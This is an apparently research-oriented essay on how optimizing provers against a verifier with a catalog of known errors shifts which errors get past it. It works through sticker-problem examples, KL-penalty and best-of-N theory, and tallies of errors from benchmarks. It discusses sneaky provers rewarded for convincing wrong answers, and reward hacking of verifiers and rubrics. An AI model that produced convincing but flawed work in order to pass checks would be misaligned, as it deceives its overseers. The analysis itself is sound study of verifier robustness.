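# Where optimized provers' errors fall relative to a verifier's catalog of known errors

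## The question: which errors get past a verifier that knows a list of errors

A prover is a model that writes a solution to a problem, and a verifier is a model or program that scores the solution or judges it correct or incorrect. The names come from complexity theory, where an untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Developers of language models use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Much of this work concerns mathematics, where a bad argument can still reach the right answer, so a correct final answer does not guarantee that the solution is sound.

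Many verifiers come with an error catalog, a list of possible mistakes such as arithmetic slips, missing cases, circular arguments, and theorems applied where they do not hold. The catalog contains only mistakes that somebody has already seen or thought of, and a prover trained against the verifier may end up making others. The question is whether the prover's remaining errors after training are of types missing from the catalog, harder examples of listed types, or the same errors as before.

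### Honest mistakes and optimized errors

An honest mistake is an error by a model that was not optimized against the verifier in question. An optimized error comes from a prover that was trained to win that verifier's acceptance, or whose outputs were selected for it. The same wrong line can be either, depending on how it was produced. If a model was trained against one verifier, its errors still count as honest mistakes relative to another verifier that played no part in its training.

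Training can optimize a prover toward errors that its verifier misses even when nobody wants wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a prover mainly on the score that a learned verifier gave its proofs, with a smaller part of the reward for assessing its own work accurately. The prover was meant to score well by writing correct proofs, but a flawed proof that the verifier takes for a correct one earns the same score. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) deliberately rewarded some wrong answers. A prompt told its single prover model to be either helpful, with a reward for correct and convincing solutions, or sneaky, with a reward for incorrect and convincing ones.

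A sneaky prover gives researchers many optimized errors, but these may not resemble the errors of an ordinary prover. The sneaky prover has to be wrong even on easy problems, where any plausible flaw is enough. An ordinary prover has no incentive to produce a flawed solution when it can find a correct one, so its errors should cluster on the problems it cannot solve.

### The sticker problem

Ana has 40 stickers, 8 fewer than twice as many as Ben. How many does Ben have? Suppose the verifier's catalog lists two kinds of error, false calculations and contradictions between steps.

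| Solution | Working | Answer | Catalog entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2b − 8 = 40, so 2b = 48 and b = 24 | 24 | – |
| Plain slip | 2b − 8 = 40, so 2b = 48 and b = 48/2 = 23 | 23 | False calculation |
| Disguised slip | 2b − 8 = 40, so b = (40 + 8)/2 = 40/2 + 8 = 28 | 28 | False calculation |
| Mistranslation | 2b + 8 = 40, so 2b = 32 and b = 16 | 16 | None |

A verifier that redoes each calculation will catch 48/2 = 23 at once. In the disguised slip, 48/2 is written as (40 + 8)/2 and only the 40 is halved, which gives 20 + 8 = 28. The correct answer is 24, but a hasty check could miss the error because 40/2 = 20 and 20 + 8 = 28 are both true.

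The mistranslation turns "8 fewer than" into an addition, but the later steps are all consistent with the resulting equation. Taking 8 from 40 leaves 32, half of 32 is 16, and putting 16 back into the equation gives 40. The error is in translating the problem into the first equation, so a verifier can find it only by going back to the problem's wording. Twice 16 is 32, and 40 is not 8 fewer than 32. Real provers make this error too. Kirchner and colleagues printed two wrong solutions that their verifier had scored highly, and in one of them the flaw was an incorrect translation of words into equations.

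The mistranslation is uncatalogued only relative to this two-entry list. A catalog with the entry "misreads the problem" would cover it. Calling an error uncatalogued is meaningful only if the catalog existed before anybody collected the errors, because a researcher who writes the list after reading the failures will find a type for every error.

### How a catalog gets into a verifier

The most explicit route is to label the training data by error type. PathFinder-PRM, the verifier that Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built, is a process reward model, meaning that it scores each step of a solution separately. It runs twice on every step. The first run produces two labels. One marks math errors, such as bad arithmetic or algebra, a misapplied formula or an invalid implication. The other marks consistency errors, which are conflicts with the question,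 with earlier steps or with an established constraint. The second run takes the step together with these two labels and produces the reward. With Q for the question, s_t for the current step and S_<t for the steps before it:

- First run: (Q, S_<t, s_t) → M_t, C_t
- Second run: (Q, S_<t, s_t, M_t, C_t) → R_t

Here M_t and C_t are the math and consistency labels, and R_t is the reward. Naming the error type improved PathFinder-PRM's average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The version with separate math and consistency labels averaged 69.5 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 67.0 for a version with a single "error" label.

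Most of PathFinder-PRM's roughly 400,000 training examples came from a corpus in which people had marked steps as right or wrong without naming the error. Pala and colleagues had a language model add labels under three headings, which were mathematics, consistency, and whether the step was a good one to take. They then discarded every step that people had marked wrong but the model had passed on all three. This is a reasonable way to filter out labelling noise, but it also removes any error that fits none of the headings, so the catalog is closed before training starts. The verifier may still catch an uncatalogued error, because its second run reads the step itself and can score it low even when neither the mathematics nor the consistency label marks an error. PathFinder-PRM's catalog is also broader than the two-entry list in the example. Its consistency heading includes conflict with the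 question, so it may cover the sticker mistranslation.

A second route is to plant the errors by taking a correct solution, picking an error type from a list and corrupting a step to match. *FG-PRM* (2024), an early case, used six types. A language model first checked whether a step could hold an error of a given type, and a model then wrote the faulty step. Self-Play Critic, an adversarial game between models, uses a list of five. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, planted errors of 11 types in chains of symbolic logic and recomputed everything after the corrupted step, so the rest of the chain follows correctly from a false line, as b = 16 follows from 2b + 8 = 40.

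Planting errors gives exact labels, but the designer chooses the mix of errors. Three confusions between logical connectives, such as reading "exactly one of A and B" as "both or neither", account for 54% of Chi and Wang's 20,000 training examples. That share reflects their rule templates and some rebalancing, not how often these errors occur in real reasoning. Chi and Wang also turned their chains into English only after planting the errors, so the data cannot contain mistakes in translating English into symbols. They acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors of open-ended reasoning.

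The verifier's instructions can also contain the catalog, as a checklist or a rubric. *RefGrader* (2025) uses a grading prompt that requires a score from 0 to 7 and each error's location, description and type, chosen from predefined categories. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to write 12 prompts for a mid-sized open model, many of them lists of error patterns. One prompt directs the verifier to unproved claims, another to conclusions that do not follow, and another to false lemmas. Together, the prompts caught 137 of 140 errors in flawed competition proofs, while the strictest single prompt caught 108.

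That result favors long lists, with two reservations. The search refined the prompts on those same 140 proofs until hardly any error was left, so the count shows how well a list can be fitted to errors already known. The prompts were also too harsh to use alone, rejecting up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Some of the 12 prompts are closer to methods than to lists. One has the verifier try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs, which could catch an error that nobody had thought to name.

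Finally, a verifier's catalog can be implicit. If the verifier learns from proofs labeled only "correct" or "incorrect", its catalog is whatever errors the samples contained. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tried to widen that catalog by varying the sources of the problems, the models that wrote the proofs and the prompting methods. Asking a model for its own proof tends to produce mishandled cases and invented lemmas. Asking it to fill gaps in a reference proof produces small unjustified jumps, which are harder to notice. Without the variety of prompting methods, the verifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%. The reduced training set was only 32% the size of the full one, so having less data may explain part of the drop. But reducing the variety of proof-writing models left a set nearly as small, at 39%, and lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, so the range of errors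 probably matters apart from the amount of data.

The labels in such data still depend on whether the labeler can see the error. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only when five judgments by three language models all agreed, and they checked samples by hand. This filter removed flawed proofs on which the judgments differed, but a flawed proof that all five judgments passed would have entered the data marked as correct. Shao and colleagues had the same problem with a catalog that changed during training. They trained their verifier first on proofs that experts had scored, and later on new proofs from the improving prover, chosen because they were hard to verify. In the last two rounds, they labeled each proof by running the verifier itself many times and checking whether the problems it reported were real. Repeated runs find errors that the verifier catches only sometimes, but if it never catches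 a proof's error, the proof gets full marks and the next verifier is trained to accept that error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, so such mislabeling cannot have been common among the proofs they checked.

### Three possible answers

Now let a prover train on problems like the sticker problem, against the verifier with the two-entry catalog.

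The prover's errors may *shift between types*, so that slips become rare among them and mistranslations take their place. They may *shift within a type*, so that they are still false calculations, but answers like 28, with the slip disguised, replace answers like 23. Or there may be *no shift*, in which case the prover may make fewer or more errors, but slips and mistranslations keep their old proportions and are as easy to spot as before. The two shifts could also occur together, with a prover disguising its slips and mistranslating more often.

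Counting errors by type shows a shift between types but not a shift within one. If false calculations are 70% of the errors both before and after training, their share hasn't changed, even if the verifier accepted one in twenty of them before training and accepts half of them after. Detecting that change requires the miss rate, the share of errors of a given type that the verifier accepts.

The remedies also differ. If errors have moved to mistranslation, a longer catalog helps. Adding "check the first equation against the words of the problem" makes the verifier reject b = 16. The prover may then find another omission, so developers might need to extend the catalog more than once. The same addition doesn't help with b = 28, because the catalog already included false calculations. Catching that error requires more skill or effort in detection, which could come from a stronger verifier, harder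 training examples or repeated checking. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses repeated checking. Its verifier examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time, on the reasoning that only some attempts may find the critical flaw in a difficult proof. The verifier will still accept b = 16 if none of the eight checks compares the equation with the words of the problem. If errors have not shifted at all, developers can test a verifier on honest mistakes, which are easy to collect, and expect the results to hold for the prover they train against it.

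Work on rubrics shows that a verifier can get better at detecting the errors on its list and still miss errors that the list leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They separated criteria that the verifier wrongly credited from flaws that the list did not mention. A weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one. Yet even with the strong verifier, on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

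The mix of failure modes among the wrongly credited criteria barely changed during training, which on its own would suggest no shift. The parallel with error catalogs is loose, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and little went to errors it should avoid. The failure modes also describe how the verifier misjudged a criterion, in categories that Mahmoud and colleagues derived from the failures themselves. Still, problems outside the list grew while the mix within it stayed stable, so a study that sorts errors only into its catalog's types could miss a shift toward errors outside the catalog.

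## What selection and training do to the mix of errors, in theory

A prover's errors can seem to shift toward uncatalogued ones even when the prover has learned nothing. If a verifier catches catalogued errors more often than uncatalogued ones, the uncatalogued ones will make up a larger share of the errors it accepts than of all the errors the prover made. Training also changes the mix, and some of its effects increase the share of catalogued errors instead.

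### Filtering alone

Sort a prover's honest mistakes into types, and let p_k be the share of type k and a_k its miss rate. Out of 1,000 mistakes, the verifier accepts 1,000 × p_k × a_k of type k. Dividing by the number it accepts over all types gives the filtered baseline:

- Share of type k among accepted errors = p_k a_k / Σ_j p_j a_j

The numbers in the worked examples below are assumed, not measured. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are catalogued and 100 are not. If the verifier misses 10% of the catalogued errors and 50% of the uncatalogued ones, it accepts 90 catalogued errors and 50 uncatalogued ones. Uncatalogued errors are 10% of all the errors but 50/140, or about 36%, of the accepted ones. The prover has not changed, and most accepted errors are still catalogued.

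Filtering multiplies the ratio of uncatalogued to catalogued errors by the ratio of their miss rates. Here the first ratio starts at 1 to 9, and the verifier misses uncatalogued errors 5 times as often as catalogued ones, so the ratio becomes 5 to 9. Uncatalogued errors become the majority only if their miss rate is more than 9 times the catalogued one. Since no miss rate can exceed 100%, this requires the verifier to miss fewer than one in nine catalogued errors.

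A better verifier can meet that condition. If more training on the same list halves the miss rate for catalogued errors to 5%, the verifier accepts 45 catalogued errors and the same 50 uncatalogued ones as before. The total number of accepted errors falls from 140 to 95, but the uncatalogued share rises to 53%.

Repeated checking can have a larger effect. Assume that the verifier misses catalogued errors at random on each check, but always misses half of the uncatalogued errors and always catches the other half. If a solution must pass two checks, only 9 catalogued errors get through, but all 50 uncatalogued ones still do, so uncatalogued errors make up 85% of those that get through. Some errors do fool verifiers repeatedly. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.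 That result does not show whether those errors would be missing from a catalog.

Filtering also changes the mix of errors within a type. Suppose the 900 catalogued errors consist of 800 plain ones, of which the verifier misses 5%, and 100 disguised ones, of which it misses 50%. The verifier then accepts 40 plain and 50 disguised errors, the same total of 90 as before. Disguised errors make up 11% of the catalogued errors that the prover made but 56% of those that the verifier accepts.

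### Choosing among many attempts

Developers often sample N solutions and submit one that the verifier accepts. It might seem that a larger N would search out the verifier's weaknesses, but with yes/no verdicts it doesn't. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and c the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted. If the system submits a random accepted attempt, Iyengar shows that its chance of submitting a correct solution is:

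- (c / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. Only the bracket depends on N, so more attempts make a submission more likely but do not change what the system tends to submit. The same holds with accepted errors of type k in place of correct solutions, so on any one problem the uncatalogued share is 36% at every N. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) likewise found that resampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual accuracy that persisted as N grew.

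When a prover keeps trying until the verifier accepts, the mix of accepted errors across several problems can change even if the mix on each problem stays the same. Suppose that on an easy problem, 90% of attempts are correct and accepted and 2% are accepted errors, of which 20% are uncatalogued. On a hard problem, no attempts are correct and 2% are accepted errors, of which 52% are uncatalogued. With one attempt at each, the two problems contribute equally many accepted errors, and 36% of the total is uncatalogued. If the prover instead retries until the verifier accepts, it submits an error on the easy problem in 2 cases out of 92 and on the hard problem every time, so the uncatalogued share rises to 51%. A fair baseline for a heavily optimized prover therefore needs honest mistakes collected the same way, by resampling the starting model on each problem until the verifier accepts.

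### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for the verifier's score and penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of producing solution y, q(y) for the trained model's, and V(y) for the score. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/π₀(y)) over the solutions that the trained model writes. Training then maximizes:

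- E_q[V] − β KL(q ‖ π₀)

Here E_q[V] is the average score and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define a new distribution in which each solution's starting probability is multiplied by exp(V/β):

- π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(V(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives log π₀(y) = log π*(y) − V(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the average score and leaves β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*). A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best q is π*.

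*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) in control theory and by Ziebart (2010) in reinforcement learning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence.

With a yes/no verifier, V is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for the rest. Every accepted solution's weight is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β), whatever is wrong with it, so two accepted errors keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however weak the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that as β goes to zero, π* approaches the starting model conditioned on acceptance. In that limit, the mix of errors on a given problem is exactly the same as in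 the filtered baseline.

The table applies the formula to the example with 10% uncatalogued errors. The verifier gives a fixed verdict on each solution, and a larger 1/β means stronger optimization.

| 1/β | Miss rate, catalogued | Miss rate, uncatalogued | Uncatalogued share of all errors | Uncatalogued share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10% | 50% | 10% | 36% |
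| 2 | 45% | 88% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% | 33% | 36% |
| 6 | 98% | over 99% | 35% | 36% |

The uncatalogued share of all the prover's errors rises from 10% and levels off at 36%, while the uncatalogued share of accepted errors stays the same. A comparison of errors before and after training would therefore show a large shift between types only if it included rejected errors. The miss rates also rise steeply, because the prover now produces more of the errors that already passed. A rising miss rate therefore does not prove that the prover has found a new way to get errors past the verifier.

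The result requires a verifier that always gives a solution the same verdict. Many language-model judges vary from run to run, and training then depends on a solution's average reward, which is its chance of acceptance. In the earlier example, the 800 plain slips each have a 5% chance of acceptance. If the 100 disguised slips and 100 uncatalogued errors each have a 50% chance, strong optimization nearly eliminates the plain slips and leaves the other two groups in equal numbers, so the uncatalogued share approaches 50%. Filtering by picking a random accepted attempt would still give 36%, so training and filtering produce different mixes of errors when the judge is inconsistent.

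### When the score has grades

When accepted solutions can receive different scores, a small gap in score can greatly change their relative probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at the optimum, the original ratio of two solutions' probabilities is multiplied by the exponential of their score gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.6 × 10⁴³. A gap of only 2.2β is enough for a solution to catch up with one that was originally nine times as likely.

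It is tempting to conclude that the type with the higher average score wins, but the spread of the scores can outweigh the average. If the scores of type k are normally distributed with mean μ_k and variance σ_k², then the type's total weight in the optimum is:

- p_k × exp(μ_k/β + σ_k²/(2β²))

The mean is divided by β and the variance by β², so the variance eventually dominates as the penalty weakens. The type whose scores vary more has more solutions with exceptionally high scores, and strong optimization favors those solutions.

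Suppose that uncatalogued errors score 1 higher on average than catalogued errors, and that the variance of the scores is 1 for uncatalogued errors and 1.5 for catalogued ones. Training then multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by exp(1/β − 1/(4β²)). The last column of the table reverses the assumptions, so that uncatalogued errors score 1 lower on average but their scores have the larger variance.

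| 1/β | Uncatalogued share, higher mean but less spread | Uncatalogued share, lower mean but more spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 69% |

In the middle column, the share rises to a peak of 23%, returns to its starting value and then falls almost to zero. Researchers who stopped at 1/β = 2 would conclude that training pushes errors outside the catalog, while those who continued to 6 would conclude the opposite. The reversed case may be just as realistic, because a verifier that has not been trained on a kind of error might judge it erratically, giving most examples low scores and a few very high ones.

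Picking the top-scoring of N samples gives a rough yardstick for how much optimization these numbers represent, because it resembles the exponential optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two are close for long outputs when N is the exponential of the allowed drift. Their proof assumes a model that picks each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models whose choices depend on earlier tokens. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a variant with a random number of samples and found that its drift was almost the same as the optimum's at the same average score.

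According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), picking the best of n samples causes a drift of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. On a problem where the prover makes only errors, the drift in the middle column is 2.8 at 1/β = 2, which takes at least 46 samples. At 1/β = 4 the drift is 11.6, which takes about 300,000 samples, and at 1/β = 6 it takes more than a trillion. Selecting from samples could plausibly produce the rise in the middle column, but could hardly produce the fall. Training can cause more drift than sampling, but it too can reward high-scoring solutions only after finding them.

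The assumption that scores are normally distributed is convenient and has some support. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored 16,000 chatbot outputs with a learned reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They did not separate the outputs by error type, though the difference between types is what matters here. They also proved that if scores have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution, a model can raise its average score without limit while hardly drifting from the original model. A type of error with such scores could therefore come to dominate the mix of errors even under a strong penalty on drift.

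Grading scales usually have a top mark, however. As the penalty approaches zero, the optimum therefore keeps only solutions with full marks, in their original proportions. This limit is again a filtered baseline, where a_k is now the chance that an error of type k gets full marks. Iyengar derived the matching result for choosing the highest-scoring of many samples, where the outcome depends on how often samples in the top-scoring group are correct.

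### What the formulas leave out

The formulas describe the best possible distribution, but actual training may end at a different one. With a weak penalty, one accepted output can crowd out the others. For example, suppose a model can adjust the log-probability of each output separately, up to a common constant, and follows the exact gradient of its acceptance rate A with no penalty. If two accepted outputs have probabilities q₁ and q₂, the logarithm of q₁/q₂ changes at the rate (q₁ − q₂)(1 − A). The more common output therefore becomes even more common relative to the other until the verifier accepts everything the model produces.

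The race depends on the probability of individual outputs, not of types. Suppose that the 90 accepted catalogued errors are all different, while the 50 uncatalogued ones repeat a single trick. That trick is 50 times as common as any competitor, so it can win even though uncatalogued errors started as the minority. If the catalogued errors repeated one trick and the uncatalogued ones varied, the race would favor a catalogued error. When a run collapses onto one output, its uncatalogued share ends at either 0% or 100%, so an average over many runs may not describe any of them.

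Dymetman demonstrated a collapse on sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with a verifier that accepted a sequence if its first and last symbols matched. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before, so it could not represent the filtered baseline. At 1/β = 5, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, although the other six accepted sequences make up about 49% of the filtered baseline. At 1/β = 10, it put 97% on 000 alone.

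Larger models narrow in a similar way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on tasks with many correct solutions and found less variety afterwards in 14 of 15 comparisons. Of 128 Python test problems, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22. They attribute the narrowing to the dynamics of training, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective. For yes/no rewards without a penalty, the dynamics look like the better explanation, because the expected reward is the same whether the model always gives one accepted solution or mixes several.

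These experiments counted correct solutions, but training can also collapse onto an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of imperfect verifiers, describes training against a yes/no judge in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. A catalog that lists only mathematical mistakes would not include empty answers.

Training can also change the mix of errors without a collapse, because outputs share the model's parameters and rewarding one changes the probability of others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which accepted errors become more likely relative to correct solutions. By the same calculation, uncatalogued accepted errors become more likely relative to catalogued ones if the update that raises the overall acceptance rate raises their log-probability faster. A habit such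 as skipping steps might make many uncatalogued errors more likely at once, and a habit of checking arithmetic might do the reverse.

#### Errors that the starting model never makes

The exponential formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an error with probability zero stays at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a drift penalty prevents collapse because any output with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability in the optimum. This guarantee is weak, because that probability may be far too small for the output ever to appear.

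Language models give almost every possible text a tiny positive probability, so in practice an error matters only if training samples it. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find text that their reward model scored highly. The chatbot's log-probability for the best-scoring text they found was about −1,340. No realistic amount of sampling would produce that text, even though the verifier's weakness exists.

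Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that reinforcement learning mostly works within what the starting model can already do. In six comparisons of models before and after training, with a thousand or more attempts per question, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the starting model had never solved. They studied correct answers, but the same limit should apply to errors, since training cannot reward an error the prover never makes. The limit isn't absolute, because early training may make a rare error common enough to sample, and later training can then reinforce it.

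#### Retraining the verifier

The formulas hold the verifier fixed, but developers often collect the errors it missed and retrain it on them. Suppose they add a fifth of the uncatalogued errors to the catalog, and the verifier learns to catch them as reliably as the errors already there. Out of 1,000 mistakes, 80 are now uncatalogued and 920 catalogued. The verifier accepts 40 of the 80 and 92 of the 920, so the uncatalogued share of accepted mistakes falls from 36% to 30%.

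Most of that fall comes from relabeling. If the developers had added the same 20 errors to the list and the verifier had not improved, it would have accepted 40 uncatalogued and 100 catalogued errors, and the uncatalogued share would have been even lower, at 29%. The total number of accepted errors is the better measure of progress, and it fell only from 140 to 132. This is another reason to judge errors against a catalog that was fixed before they were collected.

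The prover will also train against the new verifier, which changes both p_k and a_k. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training, because training moves the robot's behavior toward the cases the verifier gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one. Repeated retraining can still help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that in simulations with learned reward models, it reduced the exploitation of scoring errors but never eliminated it, and the gains leveled off after about three rounds. Kirchner and colleagues' soundness theorem concerns an idealized endpoint of such a process, not the mix of errors along the way.

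Retraining also depends on somebody finding the errors that the verifier accepted. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor can find them from the training record alone, because the record looks the same whether an accepted solution is right or wrong, so developers need outside evidence, such as human audits.

### When errors leave the catalog

Optimization moves a prover's errors outside the catalog under some conditions but not others. In the table, u stands for uncatalogued errors and c for catalogued errors. The yes/no row covers only accepted errors, while the other rows cover all of the prover's errors.

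| Setting | The uncatalogued share rises above its honest share if | Uncatalogued errors become the majority if |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent yes/no verdicts | a_u > a_c | a_u/a_c > p_c/p_u |
| Normal scores, with mean higher by m and variance higher by d for uncatalogued errors | m/β + d/(2β²) > 0 | m/β + d/(2β²) > log(p_c/p_u) |
| Scores with a top mark, very weak penalty | Uncatalogued errors get full marks more often | The ratio of those rates exceeds p_c/p_u |
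| Collapse onto one wrong output | That output is uncatalogued | That output is uncatalogued |

The claim fails if the verifier catches uncatalogued errors at least as often as catalogued ones. This can happen even though nobody trained the verifier on uncatalogued errors, because some are obvious enough to catch anyway. When optimization is strong and the verifier gives graded scores, the claim also fails if the best-disguised catalogued errors score higher than every uncatalogued error. How often verifiers miss each type has to be measured.

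The claim about *training* is stricter because it requires an uncatalogued share above the filtered baseline. In the running example, a share of 36% would not support it, because filtering the starting model's mistakes produces the same figure. In theory, training could push the share higher through graded or inconsistent verdicts that favor uncatalogued errors, spillover between outputs, or collapse.

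Errors can shift within a type even if the verifier is equally good at catching every type, as long as some errors of that type are harder for it to catch than others. Almost any type broad enough to appear in a catalog has this variation in difficulty, as the sticker problem's 48/2 = 23 and its disguised counterpart show. It is therefore safer to predict harder examples of listed errors than a move out of the catalog, which depends on the particular verifier and prover.

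## Honest mistakes by type, and how to compare them with optimized errors

Researchers need to know how honest mistakes divide by type before they can say that a prover's errors have shifted. *AdvancedMathBench* breaks down errors by type on 245 proof problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at doctoral qualifying exam level. It compares GPT-5.5-xhigh, which had the best score of the 11 models and settings tested, with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model that had one of the worst. Neither model had trained against the benchmark's verifier.

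| Group of errors | What goes wrong | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The proof misreads the problem or aims at the wrong conclusion | 41 (43.6%) | 48 (27.1%) |
| Assumption | The proof adds a condition the problem does not give, or applies a theorem without its conditions | 12 (12.8%) | 17 (9.6%) |
| Reasoning | A step is unjustified, circular, false or miscalculated | 26 (27.7%) | 81 (45.8%) |
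| Structure | Part of the argument is missing, or a step cites the wrong earlier step | 2 (2.1%) | 18 (10.2%) |
| Other | None of the above | 13 (13.8%) | 13 (7.3%) |
| Total | | 94 | 177 |

The two models made similar numbers of strategy errors, but these make up a much larger share of the stronger model's total because it avoided most of the reasoning and structural errors. Each model also made 13 errors outside the taxonomy, which are nearly twice as large a share of the stronger model's smaller total.

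The two columns describe different models, and the obvious difference between them is ability. If they described a single prover after and before training, its uncatalogued share would have nearly doubled and its structural errors would have almost vanished, and a reader might conclude that it had learned to avoid the errors the verifier checks for. But reinforcement learning usually makes a prover more able as well as better at winning acceptance, so a before-and-after count mixes the two effects. The counts are also small, and a gap this large would turn up about one time in 12 even if the true uncatalogued shares were equal.

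Stronger models do not always have a larger share of uncatalogued errors. In *ComBench*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) graded 400 proofs from each of ten models on olympiad combinatorics problems. Errors labeled "other" made up 1.7% of the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and 6.1% of those of the weakest, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The share for the most common failure, missing the central idea of the proof, was nearly the same for both, at 49% and 50%. Part of the disagreement with *AdvancedMathBench* may arise because Zhang and colleagues, after counting, moved every mathematical error type below 2% of the total into "other", so that category includes errors that had a name.

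Researchers also need a rule for failures that are not mathematical. SU-01, another of the ten models, had 319 failures, of which 187 had no score because of missing content or a fault in parsing or evaluation. A catalog of mathematical errors would cover none of these 187, and a study that counted them as uncatalogued would report an uncatalogued share of at least about 59%.

The prompt can also change the mix of errors. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) reports that giving models general instructions to reason step by step, without further training, reduced logical errors in their proofs but increased hallucinations.

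All these counts depend on who judged the proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* used its own verifier, which rejected 85% of flawed proofs and about 21% of correct ones on a held-out set. If those rates held for the two provers, about 39% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures and about 5% of the weaker model's would be correct proofs. The real shares are probably lower, because the held-out proofs came from a collection chosen for being hard to judge. But a stronger prover produces more correct proofs that a verifier can reject, and some wrongly rejected proofs may have been counted under "other". The counts also leave out flawed proofs that the verifier accepted.

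### Which errors verifiers miss

For accepted errors, *AdvancedMathBench* has a separate set of 888 expert-checked proofs. The same two models judged them, this time as verifiers. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs and Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251.

| Group of errors | Missed by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B | Ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 11 (9.8%) | 34 (13.5%) | 0.32 |
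| Assumption | 1 (0.9%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 74 (66.1%) | 152 (60.6%) | 0.49 |
| Structure | 25 (22.3%) | 59 (23.5%) | 0.42 |
| Other | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1.00 |

Both verifiers judged the same proofs, so the unknown number of errors in each group cancels out, and dividing one verifier's count of missed errors by the other's gives the ratio of their miss rates. The stronger verifier missed about a third as many strategy errors as the weaker one but half as many reasoning errors, so reasoning errors make up a larger share of its misses. This is the filtering effect from the previous section, here between two verifiers.

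Structural errors make up 22.3% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses and 2.1% of its own errors, but this gap doesn't show that structural errors are especially hard to catch, because the two figures describe different proofs. The misses come from a set of 888 proofs written by various models. Calculating a miss rate would require the number of structural errors among those 888, which the breakdown does not give.

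Only one missed error for each verifier fell outside the taxonomy. This suggests, though less strongly than it may appear, that most of the errors verifiers accept are of familiar types and are simply hard to see. One type, the unjustified logical leap, accounts for 51 of the 112 misses and 100 of the 251, and it is broad enough to cover many unfamiliar mistakes. The benchmark's developers also selected proofs on which repeated runs of Intern-S2-Preview-35B disagreed, which would tend to remove flawed proofs that this verifier accepts every time. A prover trained against this verifier would be most rewarded for those proofs.

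### A filtered baseline from 97 flawed proofs

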